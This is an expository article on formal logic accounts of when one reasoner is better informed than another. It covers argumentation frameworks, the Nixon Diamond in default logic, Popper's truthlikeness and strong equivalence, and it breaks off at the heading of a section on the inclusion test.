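# How to Tell Which of Two Reasoners Is Better Informed

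## The question of who knows more

An agent's informedness on a question is how well its information and arguments support its position, whether or not that position is true. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. Logicians, philosophers and economists have tried to say when one agent is better informed than another. The answer matters most to people who must decide whom to listen to.

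Suppose a pension fund's trustees ask two consultants whether the fund's investment strategy will still let it pay its pensioners in thirty years. One says yes and the other says no. The trustees cannot check who is right, because they lack the training and the outcome is decades away, but they must hire one of the consultants and want the one who knows more. They are outside assessors, people who must judge which agent is better informed without independent access to the truth. They need to know what "better informed" means when nobody can appeal to the truth, and how a non-expert could detect it. The definition has to come first, because nobody can tell whether a test of expertise works without some account of what it should detect.

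### Where the question arose

Staab and Caminada (2009), computer scientists at the University of Luxembourg, formalised the question while modelling markets for advice. In *Assessing the Impact of Informedness on a Consultant's Profit*, they described clients who cannot assess what they buy and consultants who know this. Real expertise takes time and money to acquire, but a consultant who merely seems expert can charge the same fee. To study such consultants, they needed to represent degrees of informedness, so they defined a formal relation, "at least as informed as", always relative to a particular argument.

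Staab and Caminada were more explicit about where the trouble is worst in their next paper, *On the Profitability of Incompetence*. They mention forecasts of climate change, the world's energy resources and the long-term strategy of a pension fund. An expert in these fields may not learn whether a prediction was right until the end of a working life. Until then, a critic can only test the prediction against objections that anyone could raise with present information.

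This work led to a research project called Logical Approaches for Analyzing Market Irrationality (LAAMI). According to Caminada's project list, *Involvement in Grants and Projects*, it ran from 2011 to 2012 with funding from FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, and with the Luxembourg School of Finance as partner. Podlaszewski (2012), in *Argumentation as non-monotonic logic formalism in Analyzing Market Irrationality*, describes the project's subject as a market that mainly sells information and complex analysis on issues where there is no immediate feedback from the world. Besides individual clients overpaying, the worry was that whole markets could come to share unfounded beliefs if poor analysis became the usual product.

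Studying whether more knowledgeable agents earn more money requires a criterion for who knows more, as Caminada points out in *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness* (2011). Caminada and Sakama give a more general motive in a 2015 paper with the same title. They ask how anyone who hires an expert can be sure that the person has expertise, and how to define expertise at all.

Both versions compare agents on one topic at a time. If one expert knows more about climate change and another knows more about financial markets, there may be no answer to which of them knows more overall, though there may well be one for each topic. The trustees lose nothing by this restriction, since they do not care what their consultant knows about climate unless it bears on pensions. But narrowing the topic does not always make two agents comparable. The solvency of a pension fund depends on both interest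 rates and life expectancy, and one consultant may know everything about interest rates while the other knows everything about life expectancy.

### Reasoning that new information can undo

The comparison would be fairly easy if people reasoned only by deduction. Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more. An agent who learns more therefore never loses conclusions, and when one deductive reasoner has all the premises of another, the better informed one has at least as many conclusions.

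Most everyday reasoning is what logicians call "nonmonotonic", meaning that new information can give us reason to withdraw a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so that the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Ruhr University Bochum's *What is Nonmonotonic Logic?* gives the example of a person who looks out of the window in the morning, sees wet streets and infers that it rained overnight. This is a good inference, but if a neighbour then mentions that a street-cleaning lorry came by at six, it is sensible to withdraw it, even though the streets are still wet. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, finds reasoning of this kind in the interpretation of experiments, medical diagnosis and practical life.

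Here the person who has talked to the neighbour knows more but draws fewer conclusions. Counting conclusions therefore doesn't show who is better informed, and a theory of who knows more has to include the arguments behind the conclusions and what counts against them.

### Arguments, attacks and labels

The theory that Caminada and Sakama use for this goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung (1995) set out to give a scientific account of the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best". The central object is the argumentation framework, a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which. Logicians write it as (Ar, att), where Ar is the finite set of arguments and att is the set of ordered pairs (B, A) such that B attacks A. One can draw a framework as a diagram, with dots for the arguments and arrows for the attacks.

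Suppose some friends are planning a picnic, and three arguments are in play.

- A: Saturday is the day for the picnic, because everybody is free. (This takes for granted that the day will be dry.)
- B: Saturday will be wet, because the forecast is for rain.
- C: The forecast is no guide to Saturday, because it is out of date; the weather service has withdrawn it.

B attacks A because it gives a reason against an assumption of A, and C attacks B. The framework is ({A, B, C}, {(C, B), (B, A)}), or C → B → A. C removes a reason to expect rain without giving a reason to expect sunshine. The philosopher John Pollock called this an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting defeater, which supports the opposite conclusion. Dung's theory does not represent this difference or anything else about an argument's internal structure. Somebody must first construct the arguments and identify the attacks,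 and the theory is then applied to the resulting graph.

A position on the picnic is then a labelling, which gives every argument one of three labels: in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided (neither). Three arguments allow twenty-seven labellings, and most of them are silly. Accepting all three would ignore the conflicts between them. Leaving all three undecided would be too timid, because nothing at all speaks against C. A labelling is complete when every argument in it meets the rule for its label:

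- an argument that is in has only attackers that are out;
- an argument that is out has at least one attacker that is in;
- an argument that is undecided has no attacker that is in, and has at least one attacker that is not out.

The last rule keeps people from abstaining out of laziness. The only reason a person may suspend judgement on an argument is that they have sufficient grounds neither to accept it nor to reject it.

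In the picnic example, nothing attacks C. An argument can be out only if at least one of its attackers is in, and undecided only if at least one is not out, so C must be in. C attacks B, which rules out both "in" and "undecided" for B, so B is out. A's only attacker is B, so A is in. Exactly one of the twenty-seven labellings is therefore complete, and under it the friends go to the park.

The same procedure gives other results for people who know less:

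| Arguments the planner knows | C | B | A | Picnic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | in | yes |
| A and B | – | in | out | no |
| A, B and C | in | out | in | yes |

The planners in the top and bottom rows agree about Saturday, but only the one in the bottom row can answer a friend who brings up the forecast.

Some frameworks have several complete labellings. For example, two weather services might issue opposite forecasts for Saturday, each with good reasons to think the other uses a faulty model. The two arguments attack each other. One may accept the dry forecast and reject the wet one, do the reverse, or suspend judgement on both, and all three labellings are complete. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin use mutual attack in *An introduction to argumentation semantics* to show that labelling a framework does not yet settle the status of any single argument, because someone still has to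 combine the labellings into one assessment.

Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, combine them in the most direct way. They describe a complete labelling as a reasonable position, one that other people may reject but that its holder can defend from within. The status of an argument is then the set of labels that it receives in the complete labellings of the framework, which is to say the set of labels one could reasonably give it. Three labels have eight subsets, but only six can occur:

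| Status | Wu and Caminada's name | A small case |
|---|---|---|
| {in} | strong accept | nothing attacks the argument |
| {in, undecided} | weak accept | D, if D and E attack each other and E also attacks itself |
| {in, out, undecided} | undetermined borderline | either of two arguments that attack each other |
| {undecided} | determined borderline | an argument that attacks itself and has no other attacker |
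| {out, undecided} | weak reject | E, in the same pair as above |
| {out} | strong reject | an argument whose attacker has no attackers |

The empty set cannot be an argument's status because every framework has at least one complete labelling. The set {in, out} is also impossible. Suppose an argument is in under one complete labelling and out under another. Every framework also has a most cautious complete labelling, the grounded one, in which an argument is in only if it is in under all the others. Our argument is out under one of the others, so it cannot be in under the grounded labelling. If it were out there, one of its attackers would have to be in, and that attacker would then be in under every complete labelling. But all the argument's attackers must be out in the labelling where the argument is in. The argument is therefore undecided under the grounded labelling, so its status includes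 all three labels, and a reasonable person could decline to judge it as well as accept or reject it.

Two agents disagree about A when A has a different status in each agent's framework. This definition is fine-grained enough that an agent who strongly accepts A disagrees with one who weakly accepts it. Caminada and Sakama leave open whether a coarser measure, such as whether A is in under the grounded labelling, would work as well.

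### The universal framework and its private parts

So far each planner has had a separate framework. As a common standard for comparing planners, Caminada and Sakama assume a universal framework that contains all valid arguments, meaning every argument that one could build from all the information available in the world. Many valid arguments are still defeated, and the universal framework contains the rainy forecast B as well as C.

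Each agent knows part of the universal framework. If Ar_U and att_U are the framework's arguments and attacks, then agent X knows some subset Ar_X of Ar_U, and exactly those attacks in att_U that connect two arguments in Ar_X. This makes the substantial assumption that an agent who knows two arguments also knows whether one attacks the other. The defence is that someone who knows an argument knows what it rests on, how it works and what it concludes, and can see from this whether another argument attacks it.

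The assumption of a universal framework matters when two people pool what they know. Suppose Ann knows A and B, while Ben knows A and C. Ben has heard that the weather service withdrew its forecast but never learned what the forecast was. Ann would cancel and Ben would go. Neither has noticed that C attacks B, because neither has held both arguments. In the pooled framework, the attack of C on B is included, so B is rejected and the picnic is on. In 2009, Staab and Caminada worked without a universal framework and defined pooling as joining the two lists of attacks that the agents already had. The later definition is better because the 2009 one, taken literally, omits the attack of C on B, so Ann's cancellation stands even though both friends now have the news that should overturn it.

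In this model, the status of an argument depends only on the framework, so two agents who know the same arguments can never disagree. Every dispute about A arises because one side has an argument that the other lacks. Real experts may have read all the same papers and still disagree about whether an objection applies to a theory, and some of them hold bad arguments. The model rules out both possibilities, because its agents make no mistakes and differ only in which arguments they have come across. That simplification is reasonable for a study of informedness, which is about having the relevant material, but it leaves out much of what clients fear in an adviser.

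Caminada and Sakama point out that the agents lack full access to the universal framework and to each other's private frameworks. The pension fund's trustees have even less access. Although a definition of "better informed" may refer to the universal framework, a test that an outside assessor could carry out must work without it.

### Three conditions on a ranking

An obvious candidate definition is that X is at least as informed as Y, written X ≽ Y, exactly when X knows every argument that Y knows. The rankings this gives are hard to dispute, but there are very few of them. If every agent has made an observation that nobody else has made, each has an argument that the others lack, so no two agents are comparable. The trustees couldn't use this definition to decide which of their two consultants is better informed.

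Caminada and Sakama therefore look for a more generous relation, one that keeps these safe rankings and adds others. They require at least three things of it, for all agents X, Y and Z:

- Inclusion: if Y's framework is part of X's framework, then X ≽ Y.
- Reflexivity: X ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

A preorder is a reflexive and transitive relation. It may leave some pairs of agents unranked, and it may rank two different agents as equals. X is strictly better informed than Y when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X.

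Inclusion implies reflexivity, since every framework is part of itself. It is also a stronger requirement than it looks. A planner who knows only A wants to go to the park, as does one who knows all three arguments, but one who knows A and B wants to stay at home. By inclusion, the planner who knows A and B ranks at least as high as the one who knows only A and has never heard a forecast, even though the second planner has the better plan. Informedness, as defined here, is a matter of support, so an agent does not become less informed by taking a relevant forecast into account. Anyone who finds the ranking absurd is probably thinking of informedness as a matter of being right.

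Transitivity matters most to the person looking for an adviser. Caminada and Sakama observe that such a person wants an adviser who is as informed as possible, and so will rank advisers by how informed they are. Suppose that Ruiz is better informed than Shah, Shah better informed than Tan, and Tan better informed than Ruiz. Whichever one the client hires, one of the other two would have been a better choice. A client who paid a small fee for each improvement would move from Tan to Shah, from Shah to Ruiz and from Ruiz back to Tan, ending up with the original adviser and less money. Transitivity rules out such circles, so in any finite group at least one adviser has no better-informed rival.

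A milder failure of transitivity also causes problems. Ruiz may rank at least as high as Shah, and Shah at least as high as Tan, while nothing follows about how Ruiz compares with Tan. A client who has made only the first two comparisons then has no grounds for ruling out Tan. If the relation is transitive and ranks every pair, a client can find a best adviser among twenty in nineteen comparisons by keeping the winner each time. Without transitivity, the client may need to compare all 190 pairs, and even then there may be no best adviser.

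The three conditions do not settle what the relation should be. The strict definition that ranks hardly anyone satisfies all of them, and so does the useless one that declares all agents equally informed. A good definition differs from these two in how it treats particular cases, so Caminada and Sakama also ask for one that handles a number of examples without straying too far from most people's intuitions. They ended their paper by asking whether any reasonable definition can satisfy the conditions and also handle the examples. Caminada (2018), in *Some Open Issues in Argumentation and KR*, still listed the use of argumentation to model justified belief as an unsolved problem.

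## Comparing conclusions in the case of Nixon's pacifism

Ann and Ben both know that Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. They also both know that Quakers are normally pacifists, but only Ben knows that Republicans normally are not. If somebody asks whether Nixon was a pacifist, Ann says yes and Ben says he can't tell. A listener who judges only by their answers will think Ann is better informed, although Ben knows everything she knows and one more rule.

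Logicians call this example the Nixon Diamond. *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) treats it as the standard case of information that leads to more than one set of conclusions. The example is simple enough that we can work out exactly what Ann and Ben may each conclude.

### Ann's one set of conclusions and Ben's two

Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980, adds default rules to ordinary deductive logic. The default rule α : β / γ means that if you have α, and β is consistent with what you believe, you conclude γ. Write Q for "Nixon was a Quaker", R for "Nixon was a Republican" and P for "Nixon was a pacifist". The rule about Quakers is Q : P / P, and the rule about Republicans is R : ¬P / ¬P. A default theory consists of a set of facts and a set of default rules. Ann's theory has the facts Q and R and only the Quaker rule. Ben's has the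 same facts and both rules.

Whether a rule may be used depends on everything the reasoner ends up believing, including things inferred later, so one cannot just apply the rules until they run out. Reiter's solution was to guess the final set of beliefs and then check the guess. Delgrande and Schaub set out the check step by step in *Reasoning credulously and skeptically within a single extension*. It starts with the facts. Each step takes all the deductive consequences of what has been derived so far, and adds the conclusion γ of every rule whose α has already been derived and whose β does not contradict the guessed set. If the steps together produce exactly the guessed set, that set is an extension of the theory, meaning a set of beliefs that one could reasonably hold given this information.

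Ann has a single extension, which consists of Q, R, P and all their deductive consequences. To check this guess, we start with what she knows, Q and R. The guess does not contain ¬P, so the Quaker rule adds P, and the result matches the guess. No other guess works. If a guess contains ¬P, it blocks the Quaker rule, and then nothing produces ¬P. If it does not contain ¬P, the rule applies and adds P, which gives the same extension again.

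Ben has exactly two extensions, one in which Nixon was a pacifist and one in which he was not. The guess that contains P blocks the Republican rule and allows the Quaker rule to apply, so it passes the check. The guess that contains ¬P blocks the Quaker rule instead and also passes. A guess that contains neither fails because both rules apply and produce a contradiction that was not in the guess. A guess that contains both fails because it blocks both rules, leaving only Q, R and their consequences.

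### Firm conclusions and possible ones

To decide what to believe, Ben could pick one of the two extensions and stick to it. Horty finds this sensible enough, and people often do it. But another person with the same information might pick the other extension, so we can't learn from Ben's choice what the information supports.

Ben could also accept whatever is in at least one extension. These credulous conclusions include both P and ¬P, but not the conjunction "P and ¬P", which is in neither extension. This is less odd if we read each credulous conclusion as "there is good reason to believe this". Ben then has good reason to believe that Nixon was a pacifist and good reason to believe that he wasn't, which is consistent but, as Horty points out, leaves the original question unanswered.

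The sceptical conclusions are those found in every extension, and the cautious policy is to accept only these. For Ben they are Q, R and whatever follows from those two. Ann has only one extension, so her sceptical and credulous conclusions are both Q, R, P and whatever follows from them. Her sceptical conclusions therefore include all of Ben's, as well as P.

Ann's argumentation framework has one argument about Nixon's pacifism, and nothing attacks it, so its status is {in}. Ben's has two arguments that attack each other, so each has the status {in, out, undecided}. Ann's framework is part of Ben's, so Ben is at least as informed as Ann by the inclusion condition. Ranking them by their firm conclusions gives the opposite result. Caminada and Sakama reject comparing conclusions because of cases like this one.

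Firm conclusions can also differ in how they are supported. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, that Republicans are normally hawks, and that both doves and hawks are politically extreme about the use of force. Nixon is then a dove in one of Ben's extensions and a hawk in the other, but "Nixon was politically extreme" is in both. Logicians call this a floating conclusion, because every extension supports it but no single argument for it is in all of them. The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, who devised the example, thought that Ben should obviously accept the conclusion.

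Horty doubts this and explains why with an example. The narrator's dying parents each have half a million dollars to leave. The narrator wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but will lose it unless half a million arrives within six weeks. The narrator's brother and sister, neither of whom has ever been wrong, each send a letter. The brother writes that Father is leaving his money to the brother and Mother is leaving hers to the narrator. The sister writes that Mother is leaving her money to the sister and Father is leaving his to the narrator. Both add that the narrator is in good financial shape. Both extensions contain the conclusion that the narrator will inherit half a million dollars, but the letters contradict each other about which parent will leave it, so at least one supposedly infallible sibling is mistaken.

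Suppose a cousin has read only the brother's letter. If floating conclusions count, the narrator and the cousin both firmly conclude that half a million dollars is on its way, so the comparison rates them equal on this question even though the cousin doesn't know that anyone disputes the brother's account. If floating conclusions do not count, only the cousin firmly concludes that the money is coming, so the cousin seems to know more because of having read less, as in the case of Ann and Ben.

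### Ordering default theories

Some logicians have nevertheless ranked default theories by what follows from them. The standard ranking in strict logic counts one theory as stronger than another if the first entails every formula that the second does. *Ordering Default Theories* (Sakama, 2003) develops a counterpart for default logic, where a theory yields both definite information, such as Nixon's being a Quaker, and default information, which may be sceptical or merely credulous. The paper gives each formula one of nine values that distinguish these kinds of information, and ranks theories by those values. A later version uses ten values, according to *Ordering Nonmonotonic Logic Program and its Application to Inductive Learning*, a project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants. The journal version is *Ordering default theories and nonmonotonic logic programs* (Sakama, 2005).

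The values form a bilattice, a set ordered both by how true each value is and by how much knowledge it represents. *Product representation for default bilattices* (Cabrer, Craig and Priestley, 2013) describes this structure. The smallest interesting bilattice has four values: "true", "false", "no information" and "contradiction". In the knowledge ordering, "no information" is at the bottom, "contradiction" is at the top, and "true" and "false" are between them, with neither above the other. The ten-valued bilattice that Sakama uses has three levels, each with its own "true", "false" and "contradiction", and a single "no information" below them. Every value on a higher level counts as more knowledge than any value on a lower one.

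Definite information naturally goes on the top level, sceptical default information on the middle one and credulous default information on the lowest. For Ann, "Nixon was a pacifist" is true on the middle level. Ben has a credulous case for the sentence and a credulous case against it, so for him it is a contradiction on the lowest level. Ann's value for the sentence is higher than Ben's in the knowledge ordering.

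Inoue and Sakama (2007), in *Generality and Equivalence Relations in Default Logic*, compare whole extensions instead of single formulas. They call one default theory more general than another if it gives more information, and they define this precisely in two ways taken from domain theory, the branch of mathematics that studies partial information. Let X and Y be two reasoners, each with a set of extensions.

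- Smyth ordering: X is at least as general as Y if every extension of X contains some extension of Y.
- Hoare ordering: X is at least as general as Y if every extension of Y is contained in some extension of X.

If X is at least as general as Y under the Smyth ordering, X has all of Y's sceptical conclusions. Every extension of X contains some extension of Y, so whatever is in all of Y's extensions is also in all of X's. Under the Hoare ordering, X has all of Y's credulous conclusions, since anything in some extension of Y is also in some extension of X. Inoue and Sakama prove that two default theories are equivalent exactly when they are equally general under these orderings.

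Two more people help show how the orderings behave. Dora knows only that Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, and has no rules. Cleo has both of Ben's rules and one more fact. She has read about the bombing of Cambodia, which Nixon ordered, and takes it as settled that he was not a pacifist. This fact blocks the Quaker rule, so she has one extension. Each person in the table has everything the person above has, plus one item.

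| Person | Facts | Default rules | Extensions (with all their consequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Q, R | none | {Q, R} |
| Ann | Q, R | Quaker rule | {Q, R, P} |
| Ben | Q, R | Quaker rule, Republican rule | {Q, R, P} and {Q, R, ¬P} |
| Cleo | Q, R, ¬P | Quaker rule, Republican rule | {Q, R, ¬P} |

Under the Smyth ordering, Ann ranks above Ben because her only extension contains one of his (the two are identical), but his extension with ¬P does not contain hers. Under the Hoare ordering, Ben ranks above Ann because one of his extensions contains hers, but hers does not contain his extension with ¬P. So the sceptical ordering gives the wrong answer about Ann and Ben, and the credulous ordering gives the right one.

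The credulous ordering handles new rules well, at least when they are as simple as those in the Nixon example, where β and γ are the same. Reiter proved that if a theory has only such rules, adding more of them leaves each old extension contained in a new one, a property Delgrande and Schaub call semi-monotonicity. This is the condition for ranking at least as high as before in the Hoare ordering, so learning another rule of this kind never moves a reasoner down.

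Cleo has all of Ben's information and also knows that Nixon was not a pacifist, yet she ranks below him in the Hoare ordering. Her only extension is one of his, but his extension with P is not contained in hers. The extra fact ruled out a possibility that Ben still entertains, and in this ordering that counts as a loss. The Smyth ordering correctly ranks Cleo above Ben, although it puts Ann and Ben in the wrong order. Neither ordering ranks Ann against Cleo, because each has a conclusion that contradicts the other's.

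The Smyth ordering does have one advantage over a plain list of sceptical conclusions. Ben has weighed strong reasons on both sides and Dora has never heard any, but they have the same sceptical conclusions, so we can't tell them apart from the list. The Smyth ordering ranks Ben above Dora because both of his extensions contain hers and hers contains neither of his.

Still, both orderings of default theories measure how much a theory yields, not how well supported the theory is. Suppose Ben makes up a rule that people with five-letter surnames are normally vegetarians. Both of his extensions now include the conclusion that Nixon is a vegetarian, so Ben rises in both orderings. The argumentation model avoids this problem by assuming that its universal framework contains only valid arguments.

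The logicians had other uses in mind for these orderings. Sakama wanted to compare theories that a computer program has learned from examples, where it is useful to know which theory yields more conclusions. *Generality Relations in Answer Set Programming* (Inoue and Sakama, 2006) describes related orderings as a way to compare how incomplete logic programs are, and adds a stronger relation that bears on programs that agree now but diverge later. Ann's theory is more complete than Ben's because it leaves fewer questions open, but she settled the question of Nixon's pacifism too early.

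### Strict reasoners

It would be convenient if defeasible rules were the whole problem, because one could then compare conclusions safely wherever people reason strictly. But consider Fay, who uses nothing but deductive logic. She read in one biography that Nixon was a pacifist and in another that he was not, believes both, and has not noticed the conflict. From "Nixon was a pacifist" it follows that either Nixon was a pacifist or the moon is a balloon. Fay also believes that Nixon was not a pacifist, so it follows that the moon is a balloon. Any other sentence could take the place of the one about the moon. Her beliefs entail everything, and her conclusions include those of every other reasoner, living or dead. If more conclusions meant more informed, nobody could be better informed than Fay. (The knowledge ordering of a bilattice has the same feature, with "contradiction" at the top.)

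Counting the conclusions is no better. Dora has infinitely many, since from "Nixon was a Quaker" she can infer "Nixon was a Quaker or a Republican", "Nixon was a Quaker or a Republican or a Buddhist", and so on. Somebody with no beliefs about Nixon can still infer infinitely many logical truths. In any language with countably many sentences, all these sets have the same size. We can get finite counts by fixing a small vocabulary and counting sentences with the same meaning only once, but then Fay has the highest count.

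Fay's conclusions are flawed because so many of them are false, which suggests giving credit for true conclusions and taking it away for false ones.

### Popper's comparison of false theories

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a comparison of this kind in the early 1960s. He thought that science aims at truth and makes progress, but also that nearly all scientific theories turn out to be false. These views are consistent only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets. There are eight, so somebody who believes there are nine is wrong, but much closer to the truth than somebody who believes there are nine billion.

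Popper identified a theory with the set of all its logical consequences. Its truth content is the set of its true consequences, and its falsity content is the set of its false ones. Theory G is closer to the truth than theory H if two conditions hold:

- every true consequence of H is also a consequence of G, and every false consequence of G is also a consequence of H;
- G has a true consequence that H lacks, or H has a false consequence that G lacks.

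Popper's definition works well for true theories. They have no false consequences, so the one that entails more is closer to the truth. The complete truth about the subject ranks highest, and theories that contain only logical truths rank lowest. But Popper needed the definition for false theories, and in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that it never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives the following short proof.

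Suppose G is false but closer to the truth than H. Since G is false, it has some false consequence f. The second condition then leaves two possibilities.

- G has a true consequence t that H lacks. Then "t and f" is a false consequence of G. Every false consequence of G is also a consequence of H, so "t and f" follows from H, and therefore t does too. But H was supposed to lack t.
- H has a false consequence e that G lacks. Then "if f then e" is true, because f is false, and it follows from H, because e does. Every true consequence of H is also a consequence of G, so "if f then e" follows from G. Since f follows from G as well, so does e. But G was supposed to lack e.

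Either way there is a contradiction, so G cannot be closer to the truth than H.

The example of Nixon shows how adding a truth to a false theory can also add a falsehood, and how removing a falsehood can also remove a truth. Assuming he was not a pacifist, "Nixon was a pacifist" and "Nixon was a pacifist and a Quaker" are both false. The second theory adds the truth that he was a Quaker, but it also adds a falsehood, the whole conjunction, which the first does not entail. "Nixon was a pacifist and a Democrat" contains the error that he was a Democrat, which "Nixon was a pacifist" avoids. But the longer theory also entails a truth that the shorter one does not, "if Nixon was a pacifist, he was a Democrat", which counts as true in logic only because he was not a pacifist.

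Smith (1984), who also credits John Harris with the result, states in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* that one theory can be closer to the truth than another, in Popper's sense, only if the closer theory contains no false sentences. This makes Popper's definition a poor way to rank experts. A serious account of the climate, or of a pension fund's next thirty years, has hundreds of parts, and it is very unlikely that all of them are true. A single mistake prevents an expert's theory from ranking above any other, including the theory of somebody who believes only that it will either rain tomorrow or not.

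One solution, which tempted Popper, is to ignore the falsehoods and compare only the true consequences. Among false theories, however, the logically stronger one always has more true consequences, whatever it adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who falsely believes that there are nine planets. By this measure, they could get closer to the truth by adding that the planets are all made of green cheese. Philosophers call this the child's play objection. Fay is also a problem again under this proposal, because her contradictory beliefs entail every truth.

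Later philosophers have tried to do better, some by restricting which consequences count and others by directly measuring how much a theory resembles the truth. One of these may well be a good account of closeness to the truth. But it would not be an account of informedness, which is a matter of support, and an outside assessor could not apply it without knowing the truth.

### When the comparison is safe

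Comparing conclusions gives the right answer in one situation, when X and Y both reason by strict logic and start from true premises. Y's premises are among Y's conclusions, so if X's conclusions include all of Y's, X can derive every premise that Y started from. X then has all of Y's information, even if X stores it in different words. For example, someone who knows that there are between seven and nine planets can derive that there are at least zero, and is better informed than someone who knows only that there are at least zero.

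The comparison requires both strict reasoning and true premises. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, everything Ann and Ben start from is true, but the comparison still fails for them because their rules are defeasible. It also fails for Fay, whose logic is strict, because her premises cannot all be true. Even when both requirements are met, the comparison leaves many pairs unranked, such as a person who knows about planets and one who knows about electrons. The pension fund's trustees might, with some help, check whether a consultant's reasoning is strict, but they would still have to find out whether its premises are true, which they hired the consultant to tell them.

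## Comparing stored information in the case of an unreliable news channel

Ann drew more conclusions about Nixon than Ben did, but Ben knew her facts, her rule and one more rule. Comparing their stored information would therefore have ranked them correctly. This comparison also fits the ordinary meaning of "well informed", which is having a lot of information. Caminada and Sakama find two difficulties with it. The same information can take different forms, and one person may have stored material that another knows to be worthless.

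### One fact in several wordings

Suppose one pension consultant has a single note, "The fund is in deficit and its members are living longer", and another has only "The fund is in deficit". The first consultant knows more, but their files are incomparable sentence by sentence because neither contains the other's note. If the second consultant adds the note "Its members are living longer", both know the same things, even though the second has two notes and the first has one.

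When both people reason by strict logic, we can remove the effect of wording by replacing each file with everything that follows from it, since the long note and the two short ones have the same consequences. But this compares conclusions again, which loses too much when the reasoning is defeasible.

A logic program is a list of rules from which a computer derives facts. One program might have the single rule "p if q is not known", and another the single rule "p", where p is "the library is open" and q is "today is a public holiday". *A Stronger Notion of Equivalence for Logic Programs* (Wong, 2007) uses this pair to show that two programs can give the same answers and still differ.

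The answers of such a program are its answer sets, which we find by guessing and checking, much as with the extensions of a default theory. To check a guess, we delete every rule that requires something in the guess to be unknown, drop the "not known" conditions from the other rules, and derive whatever those rules yield. The guess is an answer set if it equals the result. Both library programs have the single answer set {p}. After we add the fact q to both, checking {q} in the first program deletes the rule about the library and leaves only q, so {q} is an answer set. Checking {p, q} deletes the same rule, and the guess fails because nothing is left to produce p. The first program therefore no longer yields that the library is open, while the second still does, with the answer set {p, q}.

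*Strongly equivalent logic programs* (Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde, 2001) introduced a stricter standard for such cases. Two programs are strongly equivalent if they have the same answer sets whatever further rules one adds to both. *Strong Equivalence in Answer Set Programming with Constraints* (Cabalar, Fandinno and colleagues, 2025) informally describes such programs as having "the same meaning in any context". The library programs fail this standard because adding q to both gives them different answer sets.

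Nobody can try every possible addition, because there are infinitely many, but Baumann, Rapberger and Ulbricht (2023) point out that researchers have found efficient ways to decide the question. One of these, which Wong credits to Turner, uses pairs of sets of facts (S, T), where every fact in S is also in T. A pair is a model of a program if T satisfies all the program's rules and S satisfies the rules that remain after the deletions for the guess T. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they have the same models. If p and q are the only facts considered, "p" has three models: ({p}, {p}), ({p}, {p, q}) and ({p, q}, {p, q}). The program "p if q is not known" has these three and four more, in all of which T contains q, the holiday. According to *Strong Equivalence Made Easy*, deciding strong equivalence is no harder than deciding whether two programs have the same answer sets before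 anything is added.

We can rank agents by these pairs, counting the one with fewer models as better informed because its program excludes more. Like the orderings of default theories, this ranking measures how much an agent is committed to, and the agent may have no good reason for the commitment. For example, it puts somebody who insists that the library is open above somebody who would reconsider on a public holiday. The ranking is reflexive and transitive, and it satisfies the inclusion condition because adding a rule can only remove models.

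Strong equivalence also covers only what happens when agents learn. Wong shows that strongly equivalent programs can stop being equivalent when agents forget. We can illustrate Wong's example with two lamps. Two caretakers both know that if either lamp is on, so is the other. One also has the rule that the room is dark if lamp 1 is not known to be on, and the other has the same rule about lamp 2. Their programs are strongly equivalent. If we use an operation called strong forgetting to erase everything about lamp 1 from both programs, the first caretaker has no rules left, while the second can still conclude that the room is dark.

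### Hidden differences between arguments

Two argumentation frameworks can also agree now and differ once an argument is added. *Characterizing Strong Equivalence for Argumentation Frameworks* (Oikarinen and Woltran, 2010) gives an example with three arguments, a, b and c. In one framework, a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. In the other, all three attacks are reversed. The arguments could be the testimony of three witnesses, each of whom calls one of the others a liar. In both frameworks, the only complete labelling leaves all three arguments undecided. If a new argument d attacks b, perhaps because somebody proves that the second witness was abroad, b is rejected in both frameworks. In the first, c is then accepted and a rejected, while the reverse happens in the second.

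Oikarinen and Woltran call two frameworks strongly equivalent if they still give the same results whatever framework is added to both. They prove that, when no argument attacks itself, only identical frameworks are strongly equivalent. For example, two frameworks may accept the same arguments even though the first contains an argument that the second lacks. The first cannot accept this extra argument, or the results would differ. If the argument is then added on its own to both, the first framework stays the same, but the second accepts the argument because it contains no attack on it.

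By this standard, almost any difference in what two people have stored counts as a real difference, even a difference in wording. *Equivalence in logic-based argumentation* (Amgoud, Besnard and Vesic, 2014) treats an argument as a set of premises together with a conclusion that follows from them. From the premise "if interest rates fall, the deficit grows", one can conclude the same sentence or the logically equivalent "either interest rates do not fall or the deficit grows". These are two different arguments, and in ordinary propositional logic one premise yields infinitely many.

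Amgoud and colleagues propose treating two arguments as equivalent when their conclusions are equivalent and every premise of each is equivalent to some premise of the other. If equivalent arguments attack the same arguments and are attacked by the same ones, a smaller system that keeps only one argument from each equivalent group gives the same results, apart from wording. This definition still does not make the consultant's one long note equivalent to the two short ones, because it matches premises one at a time. Amgoud and colleagues chose to match premises this way because comparing the consequences of whole sets would make all contradictory sets equivalent, whatever they were about.

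Caminada and Sakama can leave wording aside because their agents take arguments from a shared universal framework. If two agents both know C, they know the same argument, and the formulations that express it have already been decided. The framework also means that an agent who hears a new argument may already hold one that attacks it, even if the agent has never had a use for it before. In Oikarinen and Woltran's proof, the person who hears the extra argument has no counterargument.

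### The inclusion test

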